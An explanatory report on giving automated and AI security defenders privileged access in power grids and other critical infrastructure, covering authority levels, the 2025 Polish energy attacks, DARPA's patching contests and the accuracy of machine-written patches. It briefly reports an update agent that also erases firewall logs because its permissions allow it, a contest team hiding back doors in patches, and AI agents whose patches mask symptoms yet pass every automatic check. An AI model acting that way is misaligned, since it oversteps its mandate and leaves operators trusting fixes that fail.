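# How critical infrastructure operators decide whether to give automated defenders privileged access

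## What is an automated defender, and what can it do with privileged access?

An automated defender is software that can find flaws in computer systems, repair them or contain intruders without a person approving each step. An old and simple example is an antivirus program that quarantines infected files. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, waterworks and hospitals, have used such security products for many years. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out in a workshop report that many of these products already relied on AI to detect malicious activity.

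Newer systems do more than detect threats. An AI defender is an automated defender whose choices come from a learned model, today usually a large language model that can run commands and query other software. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as tracking an incident over time, widening the search to related accounts and machines, and starting containment in near real time.

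To do any of this on a working machine, a defender needs privileged access, meaning rights to change how a system runs, such as by installing software, altering settings or disabling accounts. The same rights allow both helpful and harmful changes. A program that is allowed to replace a faulty file on a control server can also replace a sound one, and the operator who grants the access has to accept that risk.

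### Four jobs and the rights they need

Finding a flaw takes the least access, because the defender can work on a copy of the program in a laboratory. It reads the program's code, or feeds the program malformed input and watches for crashes. Learning which live machines contain the flaw takes somewhat more access, usually an account that can read software versions and settings but cannot change them.

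Writing a patch means changing the program to remove the flaw without breaking the rest. A defender needs the source code and somewhere to build and test the result, but it still needs no access rights to the machines that serve customers. Utilities rarely have the source code for their control equipment, so only the vendor can write patches for much of it.

An automated defender needs privileged access to install a patch because it must overwrite program files and often restart the program or the whole machine. Operators can easily give it broader rights than the task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an update agent with write access across the file system. When an insider asks it to apply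 a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Containing an intrusion means isolating a machine from the network, stopping a program or disabling an account. These are small actions, but they can require broad privileges. In Microsoft's Defender products, the component that disables a compromised account runs on the domain controller, the server that holds the accounts for an organization's whole Windows network. By default it acts there as LocalSystem, one of the most powerful accounts in Windows. Customers can substitute another account, but a utility that keeps the default gives the defender control of the server that every other login depends on, just so it can disable one account. Staff can also rehearse and schedule a patch, but they can't choose when an intrusion will need to be contained.

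### From an office server to a programmable controller

Root is the account that can do anything on a machine. The name comes from Unix and Linux, and Windows has similar accounts called Administrator and LocalSystem. On an ordinary server, such as one that runs a billing website, root can read and overwrite any file, add and remove software, create accounts, turn off security controls such as the firewall, and erase the logs that would record these actions.

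Some defenders run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory and hardware. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the security company CrowdStrike loads a kernel driver early in startup to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do. Running there carries a risk, because a crash in kernel code stops the whole machine rather than a single program.

On a grid control-center server, the same rights let someone affect equipment many miles away. The server typically runs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which collects measurements from substations and sends commands back to them. Someone with root can stop the software, leaving operators unable to monitor the grid. They can also falsify the readings on operators' screens or misuse the server's existing connections to send commands to breakers.

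A substation gateway, often called a remote terminal unit, sits at the other end of that link and passes commands and measurements between the control center and the local equipment. An attack on at least 30 wind and solar sites in Poland on December 29, 2025, showed what someone with privileged access to a gateway can do. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, a national incident response team, describes the damage device by device. On Mikronika gateways, the attacker logged in as root with the default password and ran a command meant to delete every file. On Hitachi gateways, the attacker used an account with permission to replace the firmware, the device's built-in software, and uploaded a version with 240 bad bytes at the point where the program starts. Those gateways then restarted repeatedly. The grid companies lost remote control of the sites, although the turbines and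 panels kept generating.

An automated defender that patches a gateway's firmware would need the same permission the attacker used on the Hitachi devices. If it installed a defective file, it could accidentally cause the same endless restart.

The programmable logic controller is the computer closest to the physical process. This small, rugged device reads sensors and drives a pump, valve or turbine according to a stored program. Many controllers have no root account in the usual sense. The comparable right is permission to load new control logic or firmware, which lets the holder change when a valve opens, for example. Some controllers also have a physical key switch. NIST, the US standards institute, advises in its 2023 guide to these systems keeping the key in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device. Where that position blocks programming, a remote defender cannot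 install anything until someone at the device turns the key.

### How operational technology differs from office IT

Controllers, gateways and control-center servers are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Office IT manages information, and practices that are sound there can cause harm in a plant.

In OT, human safety comes first, then protection of the physical process, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Availability, the degree to which a service keeps working correctly and fast enough, usually ranks above keeping data secret. Restarting an office file server interrupts its users for a few minutes, but a boiler keeps running while its controller restarts. Plants therefore often plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the operator test an update thoroughly before installing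 it. Regulators also set patch timetables for power utilities.

The equipment is also old. Office computers last three to five years, while OT components commonly last 10 to 15, and some systems run for more than 20. Many OT components have too little memory or processing power to run a modern security program, and some use operating systems that no longer receive patches. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) began a revision of the guide in January, but operators will replace their equipment more slowly than NIST updates its guidance.

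A utility has both business and operational technology (OT) networks, and engineers commonly picture them as layers, from field devices at level 0, through controllers and supervisory systems, to the business network at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries, places large language models mainly in the business layers, where they work on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.

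The 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter in one respect: organizations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Taken literally, that rules out root access on a control-center server but leaves room for narrower rights. Much depends on how far those rights can be narrowed before the defender stops being useful.

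### Four levels of authority

Rights determine what a defender can do. Its level of authority determines how far it may go before a person steps in. Suppose that at two in the morning a maintenance contractor's account logs on to an engineering workstation in a control center and begins copying stored passwords. The sensible response is probably to disable the account, and a defender could take part in that response in four ways:

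- **Observe.** The defender records the activity and raises an alert. Someone has to read the alert and work out what to do.
- **Recommend.** The defender proposes disabling the account and lays out its evidence. An analyst who agrees does it with the analyst's own rights.
- **Act after approval.** The defender prepares the change and waits. The analyst approves, and the defender disables the account.
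- **Act and report.** The defender disables the account at once and then notifies the analyst, who can restore it if the contractor turns out to be doing legitimate emergency work.

A defender that acts after approval needs much more access than one that only recommends actions, because it must itself have the right to disable accounts. Letting it act without approval and report afterward changes the procedure but not its rights. An approval step therefore protects well against bad decisions by the defender, but only weakly against an intruder who takes control of it, unless a separate system enforces the approval.

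Commercial products offer versions of these levels. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* distinguishes full automation, in which the software removes whatever it classifies as malicious, from semi-automation, in which some actions require approval. Microsoft recommends full automation. In January 2021, a Microsoft employee announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021) that full automation would become the default for customers who had opted into public previews. The previous default required approval for any remediation.

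According to Microsoft's configuration instructions, the "Semi" setting for a group of devices still allows automatic attack disruption, the feature that contains an attack in progress, to act without manual approval. A utility that chose "Semi" believing a person would confirm every action would have granted act-and-report authority for containment. To exclude the devices, it would have to choose no automated response, which Microsoft discourages for all but a limited number of machines.

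A defender's authority is also separate from its sophistication. Lazer and colleagues describe a five-level scale of how independently the software works, from a model that only answers single requests to one that plans, acts and learns continuously. They rate the top of the scale as very high risk and hard to audit. An operator can still confine the most capable agent to observing, and many simple antivirus programs already act and report.

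### Who takes part in the decision

NIST recommends that an OT security team include at least IT staff, a control engineer, a control system operator, a security expert, a manager and someone from physical security, and that the team consult the equipment vendor. Security staff are accountable for intrusions, so a defender that acts in seconds appeals to them. But when a defender isolates a workstation, control-room staff may lose their view of part of the grid, and they are accountable for continuous service and the safety of field crews.

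Compliance staff have to show an auditor who changed what and why. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI decisions can be hard to trace, and recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

The vendor knows the equipment best and may be the only firm able to service it. But it can withdraw support if the utility installs another company's software without the vendor's agreement, so a security team may not be free to choose a defender. Vendors are also building AI features into their own devices. The agencies advise utilities to sign contracts that give them the details of those features and the power to switch them off.

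Someone must accept the risk. Armed forces assign this task to a named official, but in companies it is often unclear who is responsible. One participant in the CSET workshop called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives pass among themselves. The workshop also found wide differences in resources between operators, which directly affect the choice of level. For example, a small utility with nobody on watch overnight gets little use from a defender that waits for approval.

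### Two errors

An operator can make a mistake by withholding access that would have stopped an attack, or by granting access that then causes an outage. An outage is visible immediately, and it is clear who or what caused it. Withholding access does no visible harm until an attack arrives, and even then people may disagree about whether the defender would have stopped it. This probably makes caution easier to justify inside a company than it should be.

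In Poland, an automated defender used its privileged access to interrupt an attempt to destroy data at a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The attempt came during cold, snowy weather, on the same day that the same attacker hit the wind and solar sites. The attacker took over privileged accounts and used the plant's own Windows management system to distribute a file-destroying program. Antivirus software did not recognize the program, but a second automated defender, which watches how running programs behave, had decoy files in place and blocked the program when it began to alter them. According to CERT Polska, this halted the overwriting on more than 100 machines where the program was already running, and a modified version failed later that day.

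If that defender had only been allowed to observe, it would have sent alerts while the overwriting continued. Earlier in the year, the software had flagged a probable theft of credentials, but detection alone did not stop an intruder from copying the plant's entire account database in July. The attacker also started a server from a separate operating system, beyond the defender's reach, and overwrote parts of its disks from there. CERT Polska (2026) has since disclosed an attack that December on a second heat and power plant, through a private mobile network connection.

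The best-known outage caused by a defender with privileged access happened on July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) of its investigation attributes the crashes to a routine configuration update that the company had released. The file caused a memory error in CrowdStrike's software, and because that software ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed, although the file was available for only 78 minutes. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $500 million.

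The case offers little evidence about how well an AI defender would choose its actions, because no AI model had made an error and most of the machines were ordinary Windows computers. It is more relevant to the risks an operator accepts by giving a defender access. CrowdStrike, quoted in The Hacker News, explained that updates of this kind are configuration data and don't change the kernel code. A customer could therefore have tested the driver thoroughly and still received a file that morning that made it crash.

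## When does an automatic patch cost more than the attack it prevents?

Even a sound patch usually requires restarting the service, and a faulty one may stop it from coming back. An unpatched flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, and often nobody does. An operator deciding whether to let a defender install patches unattended has to compare the losses from restarts, faulty patches and attacks, usually without good figures for any of them.

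In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a contest in which seven autonomous systems defended identical software for a day while referees scored every outage and every successful attack. Five of the seven lost more points by defending than they saved, according to one later calculation.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Each of the seven teams had built a cyber reasoning system, a fully autonomous program that finds, proves and patches software flaws. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) put the prize money at nearly $4 million. Nobody could intervene once the contest began, so every system had act-and-report authority over the software it defended.

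That software consisted of 82 small network services, which DARPA had commissioned for the final and seeded with flaws. Services entered and left play over 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. The systems received the compiled programs without source code. To attack a rival, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, an input that either crashed the program while forcing two of the processor's registers to specific values or made the program leak four bytes from a secret area of memory. The system negotiated the register values beforehand with the referees' software.

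In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a system defended a service by submitting a replacement program, which the referees' software installed. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, an account by members of the second-placed team, explains that each program's author supplied a generator that could produce millions of sample interactions to test whether a replacement still worked. If the replacement gave wrong answers, its score fell.

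### The price of a round offline

Each system earned a score for each service in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was set by the worse of two measures, how many test interactions the program handled correctly and how much slower or larger the patch had made it. An increase of up to 5% in running time or memory use carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no rival attacked the service successfully that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation, the score for attacks, rose from 1 for a system with no working exploit to 2 for one that succeeded against all six rivals.

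In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, replacing a service took it offline for one round, and its availability score for that round was 0. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain that they and the other organizers wanted to imitate workplaces where "downtime is very costly and rarely tolerated". Rivals could also download the new program during that round and look for remaining flaws.

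For a system with no exploit of its own, a service that worked perfectly was therefore worth:

| State of the service | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Running, no successful attack | 200 |
| Running, at least one successful attack | 100 |
| Offline for replacement | 0 |

Suppose the system patches a service before anyone has attacked it. It gives up 200 points for the round offline. After that, the patch saves 100 points in every round in which an attack would otherwise have succeeded. If *p* is the probability that a rival exploits the service at all, and *n* is the number of exploited rounds the patch then avoids, the average saving is 100 × *p* × *n*. The patch is worth installing only if that exceeds 200, which means:

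*p* × *n* > 2

An automatic patch is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than two rounds of attack when an attack is certain, or more than eight when the chance of one is one in four. These thresholds assume a perfect patch, and any chance that it breaks or slows the service raises them. Having a working exploit against rivals doesn't change the thresholds, because the evaluation factor multiplies the loss from patching and the loss it prevents equally.

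Patching loses fewer points once an attack has begun. By then the attack is real and the service is earning only 100 points a round, so taking it offline loses only 100. The patch is worthwhile if it prevents more than one further exploited round. Price and colleagues also conclude that a system should ideally have noticed a successful attack and patched at that point.

Most competitors did not play this way. Lunge Technology's contest archive lists ten replacements across five services in a single round, each of which earned its owner nothing in that round.

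### Shellphish patches everything

The best record of the losses from unattended patching comes from Shellphish, a team of researchers and students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their system, Mechanical Phish, finished third in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how the team considered patching never, only when attacked, only after launching its own attack, or always, and chose always. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team made that choice a few hours before the competition began.

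The decision to patch every service rested on an estimate that rivals would exploit about 70% of them. At that rate, a patch needs to prevent only about three exploited rounds to be worthwhile, and every service stayed in play for at least ten, so the decision looked sensible. But competitors proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, or 24%, and at that rate a patch needs to prevent more than eight exploited rounds.

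The 70% was the share of programs that teams crashed in the qualifying event. To succeed in the final, an attacker had to control what happened during a crash or extract secret data. Shellphish had used the number of flaws to predict the number of working attacks. Operators can make the same mistake when they treat a list of known vulnerabilities as a forecast of intrusions.

Mechanical Phish applied general hardening to every program without first having to find a flaw. For example, it scrambled the saved addresses that attackers often overwrite to take control. The team tested this on programs from the qualifying event, recompiled with many different settings, and fewer than 2% of the patched programs broke or fell below 85% on performance. The team was satisfied with this result and left thorough testing out of the live system, which checked only that a patched program did not crash on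 a few fixed inputs.

In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services. It withdrew 10 patches because they had broken the program and 7 because they had slowed it too much. That is 22% of the patches, more than ten times the rate in testing. The team had known that its performance measurements were poor, because they differed from DARPA's by about 10%, twice the overhead that the rules allowed without penalty. A timing bug also made the system send several different patches for the same service in successive rounds, and each one took the service offline for a round. The system made 107 submissions for the 78 services.

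Team Shellphish estimates that downtime after these submissions cost it about 17,000 points. Afterward it recalculated its score under other strategies:

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what happened) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch, but still attack | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

Mechanical Phish patched a service after attacking it, rather than waiting to detect an attack by a rival. If it could exploit the service, its rivals probably could too, or could copy the exploit from the network traffic. Detecting a rival's attack directly was harder because programs also crashed for many reasons other than exploits.

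The simulated rankings are less reliable than the direction of the change. The winning margin in the last row is about 1,500 points, or half a percent. The recalculation also appears to leave the rivals' scores unchanged, although they would have earned points from more successful attacks against an unpatched Mechanical Phish. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also point out that nobody could know before the game how many services would be exploited.

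### Most of the defending did not pay

An independent calculation by Davidson, a University of Virginia computer scientist who was on the second-placed team, supports Shellphish's diagnosis. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) calculates what each system gained or lost by defending services that somebody exploited, and separately what it lost on services that nobody exploited.

| System | Final score | Never exploited | Exploited | Net effect of defending |
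|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

Every system gained something by defending the services that were successfully attacked, but five systems lost more on the other services than they gained. Mechanical Phish's net loss of 12,146 points is close to the 12,613 that Team Shellphish thinks it would have gained by never patching.

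Based on the table, Mechanical Phish lost an average of about 408 points on each of the 62 services that nobody exploited. A single clean replacement would have taken away 200. Slow patches, broken patches and repeated submissions account for the rest, and together they raised the break-even from 2 to about 4.

Mayhem, the winner, patched only 10 programs. Brumley (2018), from the team that built it, describes the task as learning to patch vulnerable programs "or not, if installing the patch hurt performance" or broke something. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reported that Mayhem crashed more than halfway through, and Team Shellphish noted that it captured nothing after round 49. Its services kept running and earning points while it was down, and it still won by 8,000 points. Davidson ranks it sixth of seven in both attack and defense but first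 in availability.

A system that connected and then did nothing might have come third in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Team Shellphish estimates that this idle system would have scored 255,678, assuming that once an exploit had worked against any system, it would have worked against the idle one in every later round. A separate recalculation from DARPA's published score files gives 258,500, assuming perfect availability and counting a service as exploited only in rounds when an attack succeeded against at least one system.

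Both estimates could be too high, because neither can include attacks that rivals held back, and the recalculation also misses attacks that failed because every target had already patched. Team Shellphish doubts that rivals held many back, since Mayhem had left most of its services unpatched. Measurement error is probably a bigger problem. In each service's first round, before anyone could have patched it, Mechanical Phish averaged 98.2% availability while the luckiest team averaged 99.9% on identical programs. Reducing the 258,500 to match Mechanical Phish's luck gives about 254,000, which is fourth place, so the claim that a system could have won $750,000 by doing nothing is plausible but shaky.

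The recalculation is more useful for checking the break-even point against the whole game. Its total implies 259 cases in which an attack on a service succeeded somewhere during a round, or about 13 rounds for each of the 20 exploited services. Across all 82 services, the average is 3.2 exploited rounds per service, above the threshold of 2. So patching everything could have beaten doing nothing by as much as 9,500 points, if every patch had been perfect and in place before the first attack. Equally perfect patches installed on just the 20 exploited services immediately after the first attack would have gained about 20,000 points.

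Shellphish's patches were too unreliable to install everywhere, and even reliable patches would have scored higher if the system had kept them ready and waited to install them.

### The reversions that misfired

Mechanical Phish's safeguard against bad patches caused one of the worst failures of the day. If a service's measured performance fell below a threshold, the system restored the original program and never patched that service again.

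In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched a service called NRFIN_00066. Over the next two rounds, the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply, although nothing about them had changed. The system classified every patch as bad and withdrew them all. Withdrawing a patch meant replacing the service again, which took it offline for another round and restored the original flaw. The system scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 points in rounds 40, 41 and 42, while an idle system would have earned 2,900 in each.

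Team Shellphish attributes the problem to scoring "cross-talk", in which measurements of one service influenced those of others, and says that two other teams had the same trouble. Price and colleagues describe what looks like the same episode, without naming the team, but blame an unrelated service that used so much processor time that it starved the others on the same machine. They say the system responded by reverting services that were working perfectly. On either account, the safeguard acted on a real slowdown but could not tell which change had caused it.

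Some of the seven patches that Shellphish counts as too slow may have been sound but affected by this. The ten that broke their programs would still be 13% of the total, far above the rate in testing.

Another team had the opposite problem. Its system left replacements in place even after the referees reported that those replacements had no availability. The developers told Price and colleagues that they had made a last-minute decision to remove the code for responding to poor availability.

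If a defender automatically removes its patches whenever a machine slows down, an attacker who can slow the machine can get the patches removed. One team built attacks that stole the secret data and then put the victim's program into an endless loop, using up processor time on the shared machine. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this lowered anyone's score.

### What still applies

The contest's rules penalized downtime heavily. Services stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average, so the downtime from a single patch took up about 6% of a service's life. For a server that runs for a year between upgrades, that would be three weeks offline for each patch. The rules penalized successful attacks lightly, since an exploited service lost half its value for the round and could earn the full amount in the next. Nothing in the contest resembled the destruction of files or firmware that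 the Polish energy companies suffered in 2025.

On ordinary office systems, by contrast, repairing what a patch breaks can take far less time than recovering from an attack. In a message published by Openwall (2020), an administrator who had worked on large US government networks reported that fixing a database connection broken by a patch took about 30 minutes, while rebuilding a compromised server and restoring its database took about two days. If two days means 48 hours, the rebuild took nearly 100 times as long. Even if every patch broke the connection, patching would save time overall if more than about one patch in a hundred prevented a compromise. The administrator installs patches immediately, which these figures justify. But the figures come from one person's experience, and fixing a broken connection at a substation can require a drive of several hours.

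The success rates are even more out of date. The contest ran on a custom operating system with seven system calls, the requests a program can make to the operating system, while Linux has more than 300. Some of the services were so small that a patch that needed one extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their patching method would work well on large, complex programs. A utility would also have refused the patches because Shellphish hid a back door in each one to punish any rival that copied it. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, described in *SoK* (2026), used real open-source software and is a better guide to how well machines patch now.

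The low rate of attack was partly an accident. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, in part because a stray line of code disabled its attacks on services made up of several programs. If it and its rivals had turned most of those crashes into attacks, the share of services exploited might have been closer to half, and patching in advance would have looked much better. Davidson notes that human teams easily beat the systems of that time. Attackers with today's models would presumably exploit more than 20 of the 82 services.

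Outside the contest, the base rate is low for a different reason. Red Hat's *Patch management needs a revolution, part 4* argues that attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities, and that patching everything is often done for compliance. Red Hat has an interest in this argument because its customers ask it for patches. Even if the average risk is low, the risk can still be high for the few flaws that attackers do exploit, and a defender that can identify those flaws needs to make far fewer changes.

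A utility can't use any of the contest's percentages directly in its own decision, but the structure of the costs still applies. Installing a patch has a guaranteed immediate cost and may cause a failure, while its benefit depends on an attack that may not happen.

### The break-even for a utility

A utility rarely chooses between patching and never patching. It usually chooses between letting the defender install a patch now and holding it until the next planned outage, when staff have tested it and the interruption costs little. Installing it now is worthwhile if:

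*p* × *s* × *L* > *D* + *q* × *B*

Here *p* is the probability that someone attacks through this flaw before the planned outage, *s* is the share of such attacks that the patch would stop, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack. On the other side, *D* is the extra cost of interrupting the service now, *q* is the chance that the patch has a fault that testing would have caught, and *B* is the cost of the resulting failure.

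The figures below are invented to show how the formula works, except for the two failure rates, which Shellphish saw in testing and in the field. In this example, a control-center server has a flaw, a planned outage is 30 days away, an attack would cost $4 million, and a patch would stop three-quarters of such attacks.

| Illustrative case | *q* | *D* | *B* | Patch now if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
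| One server, reliable patches | 2% | $10,000 | $500,000 | 0.7% |
| One server, unreliable patches | 22% | $10,000 | $500,000 | 4% |
| Standby server, unreliable patches | 22% | $1,000 | $50,000 | 0.4% |

A utility that believed the test results would let the defender patch whenever the chance of an attack within the month was above 0.7%. If the field rate was correct instead, the utility would lose money on every patch made when that chance was below 4%. In this example, a standby server that can take over immediately helps more than better patches, because it reduces the cost of both the interruption and the failure. It helps only if the defender doesn't patch both servers at the same time.

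The formula applies only to changes that cannot endanger anyone, because NIST's rule that a security measure must not impair safety takes priority over cost. A utility might also reasonably refuse a small chance of a regional blackout even if the average cost looks acceptable.

The contest's best strategy, waiting for an attack and then patching, also needs adjusting for destructive attacks, because it relied on an exploited service surviving to the next round. Once an attacker has overwritten a gateway's firmware, a patch is useless. The signal to act has to come from elsewhere, such as a report of an attack on another company that uses the same equipment. Such a report can raise *p* from a fraction of a percent to well above the threshold overnight. It may also come too late, as it would have in Poland, where the attacker hit the wind and solar sites on a single day. A sensible compromise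 is to let the defender prepare and test the patch in advance, so that only the installation has to wait.

The same formula applies to containment, with *p* as the chance that an alarm is genuine. If a contractor's account starts copying passwords at two in the morning, that chance might be one in two, hundreds of times higher than the chance that an attacker will use a given flaw this month. Disabling one account also interrupts much less than restarting a control server. An operator using this formula could therefore let an automated defender disable accounts without approval but require approval to install patches.

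A utility can estimate *D* and *B* from its own outage records and get at least a rough idea of *p* from reports of active attacks. Estimating *q* requires evidence about the defender's patches, and Shellphish's experience is a reason to distrust a figure based only on the developer's own tests.

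## How often are machine-written patches correct?

The break-even formula depends on how often patches fail. In public tests since 2025, from about a quarter to more than four-fifths of machine-written security patches were correct, depending on the system, the flaw and how thoroughly someone checked. Many bad patches pass every automatic check, so a utility that relies on those checks alone will overestimate how often its defender's patches are correct.

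### The patching loop

According to *SoK*, all seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the successor to the 2016 contest, used roughly the same loop to write patches. Each system finds the cause of a flaw, writes a fix and checks it. If a check fails, the system sends the error message back to the language model for another attempt.

The search for the cause starts from a proof of vulnerability and the crash report it produces, which shows the line where the program failed. The mistake may be far from that line. For example, one function can miscalculate the size of a memory buffer, and a function in another file can write past its end much later. Programs that hang instead of crashing provide even less information about the cause. In the contest, four of the seven Java flaws that no system ever validly patched were infinite loops.

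The model then reads the surrounding code and writes a change. Team Atlanta's winning system had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch.

Next the system builds the program by compiling the changed source code into something a machine can run. A successful build rules out errors such as misspelled names, but it doesn't show that the fix works. Building can also take up much of the available time. Building Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code, took about eight minutes on a 128-core machine. For one Wireshark flaw, building used up most of the 30 minutes that Team Atlanta's system allowed.

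The system then replays the proof of vulnerability against the patched program, and if the program no longer crashes, the patch passes. But an attacker may be able to reach the same flaw with a different input, and some flaws don't appear on every run. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux machines, caused a crash only the second time the input ran. A system that replayed the input only once would pass any patch, even an empty one. The organizers ran such inputs 100 times by default.

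Testing a patch by replaying an attack also requires a failure that software can detect. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger such failures. A login server that admits the wrong person, for instance, doesn't crash. Someone has to write a test for that mistake before a replay can separate good patches from bad ones.

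Next, the project's own tests check that the program still works normally. These tests cover only the behavior that the developers thought to test, and one finalist's system skipped them. Some teams also asked a language model to criticize the patch, or fed the patched program malformed input for a few seconds or minutes. Before submitting, four of the seven systems looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop all the known crashes, to avoid fixing the same flaw twice.

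### The AI Cyber Challenge final

DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams, selected from 42, entered systems that ran for about 143 hours without developer access. The systems worked on 53 projects based on real open-source software in C and Java, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws. The organizers wrote most of these, modeling them on older flaws, so that the models could not reproduce a fix from their training data.

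A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two. Both values fell over time, reaching half at the deadline. The organizers tested each patch against their own proofs for the same flaw and those from every team, so a patch had to withstand attacks that the system that wrote it had not encountered.

| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% |
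| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% |

About 99 of the 202 patches, or 49%, were accurate. More patches may have worked than the low rates suggest, because the rules counted working patches beyond the smallest necessary set as inaccurate. *SoK* attributes Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's results to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two projects, probably because their systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

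The high rates are more misleading for a utility, because they exclude patches that stopped the attack but failed the project's tests. The organizers treated these patches as neutral, reasoning that a developer's test system would catch them. But a patch that breaks the program is what an operator fears most, so the share of Team Atlanta's patches that would have caused trouble could be higher or lower than the 16.2% suggested by its 83.8% rate.

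Shellphish's 100% accuracy is based on only 11 patches. A system that was right 76% of the time would still get 11 in a row right about once in 20 attempts. The team had patched everything in 2016 but was now selective. Its system tested each patched program with malformed input for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting. *SoK* attributes the result to this strict filtering and the particular mix of flaws, and doesn't conclude that the team had solved the problem of subtly wrong patches.

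The contest also tolerated more errors than a power company could. The organizers multiplied each project's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of accurate submissions of all kinds on that project. A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points. Guessing could therefore be worthwhile, because nobody installed the patches on a running service, where a wrong one could have caused an outage.

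### Why stability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta finished nearly 80% ahead of second place, mainly because its system kept running. The organizers released projects in seven phases. The Trail of Bits system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. The 42-b3yond-6ug system had the second-highest score for proofs of vulnerability, but a bug in its submission code limited it to 14.2 points for patches, compared with 171 for Team Atlanta.

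About half of the flaws needed only basic techniques. *SoK* estimates that a system applying those techniques reliably throughout the contest would have finished in the top three. However, accuracy decided second place. Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind.

These breakdowns make it hard to tell from the scores how well each system could patch. They would also matter to a utility, because if a defender stops working without raising an alarm, staff may assume it is still patching their machines.

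### Patches that passed every check

*SoK* also describes a side experiment on what automatic checks miss. Its authors, who include organizers and competitors, gave two simpler agents the same 63 flaws, along with proofs and crash reports. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and the other was a small agent designed for security patches. Each agent tried to patch every flaw three times. Two people then independently reviewed the patches that built correctly, stopped the attack and passed the tests.

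The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the security agent (46%), leaving valid fixes for 33 and 31 of the 63 flaws, respectively. Claude Code's success rate was 84% by the automatic results alone but 52% after review, and even the 52% counts the best of three runs.

Some of the rejected patches suppressed a symptom. A malicious document could send PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, into an endless loop. The agents tended to add a fixed limit on the number of repetitions instead of fixing the flaw that kept the loop from ending. The document then finished loading and the patch passed. But the faulty logic was still there, and a fixed limit can cut off a long, legitimate document.

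Other patches changed what the program did. Commons Compress, a library that unpacks archives, had a flaw that let an attacker use symbolic links (files that point to other files) to escape the intended folder. A correct patch checks where a link leads without changing the link. One agent's patch instead rewrote relative links as absolute ones. These would still work where the archive was unpacked but would point to the wrong place if someone moved the folder, a case no test covered.

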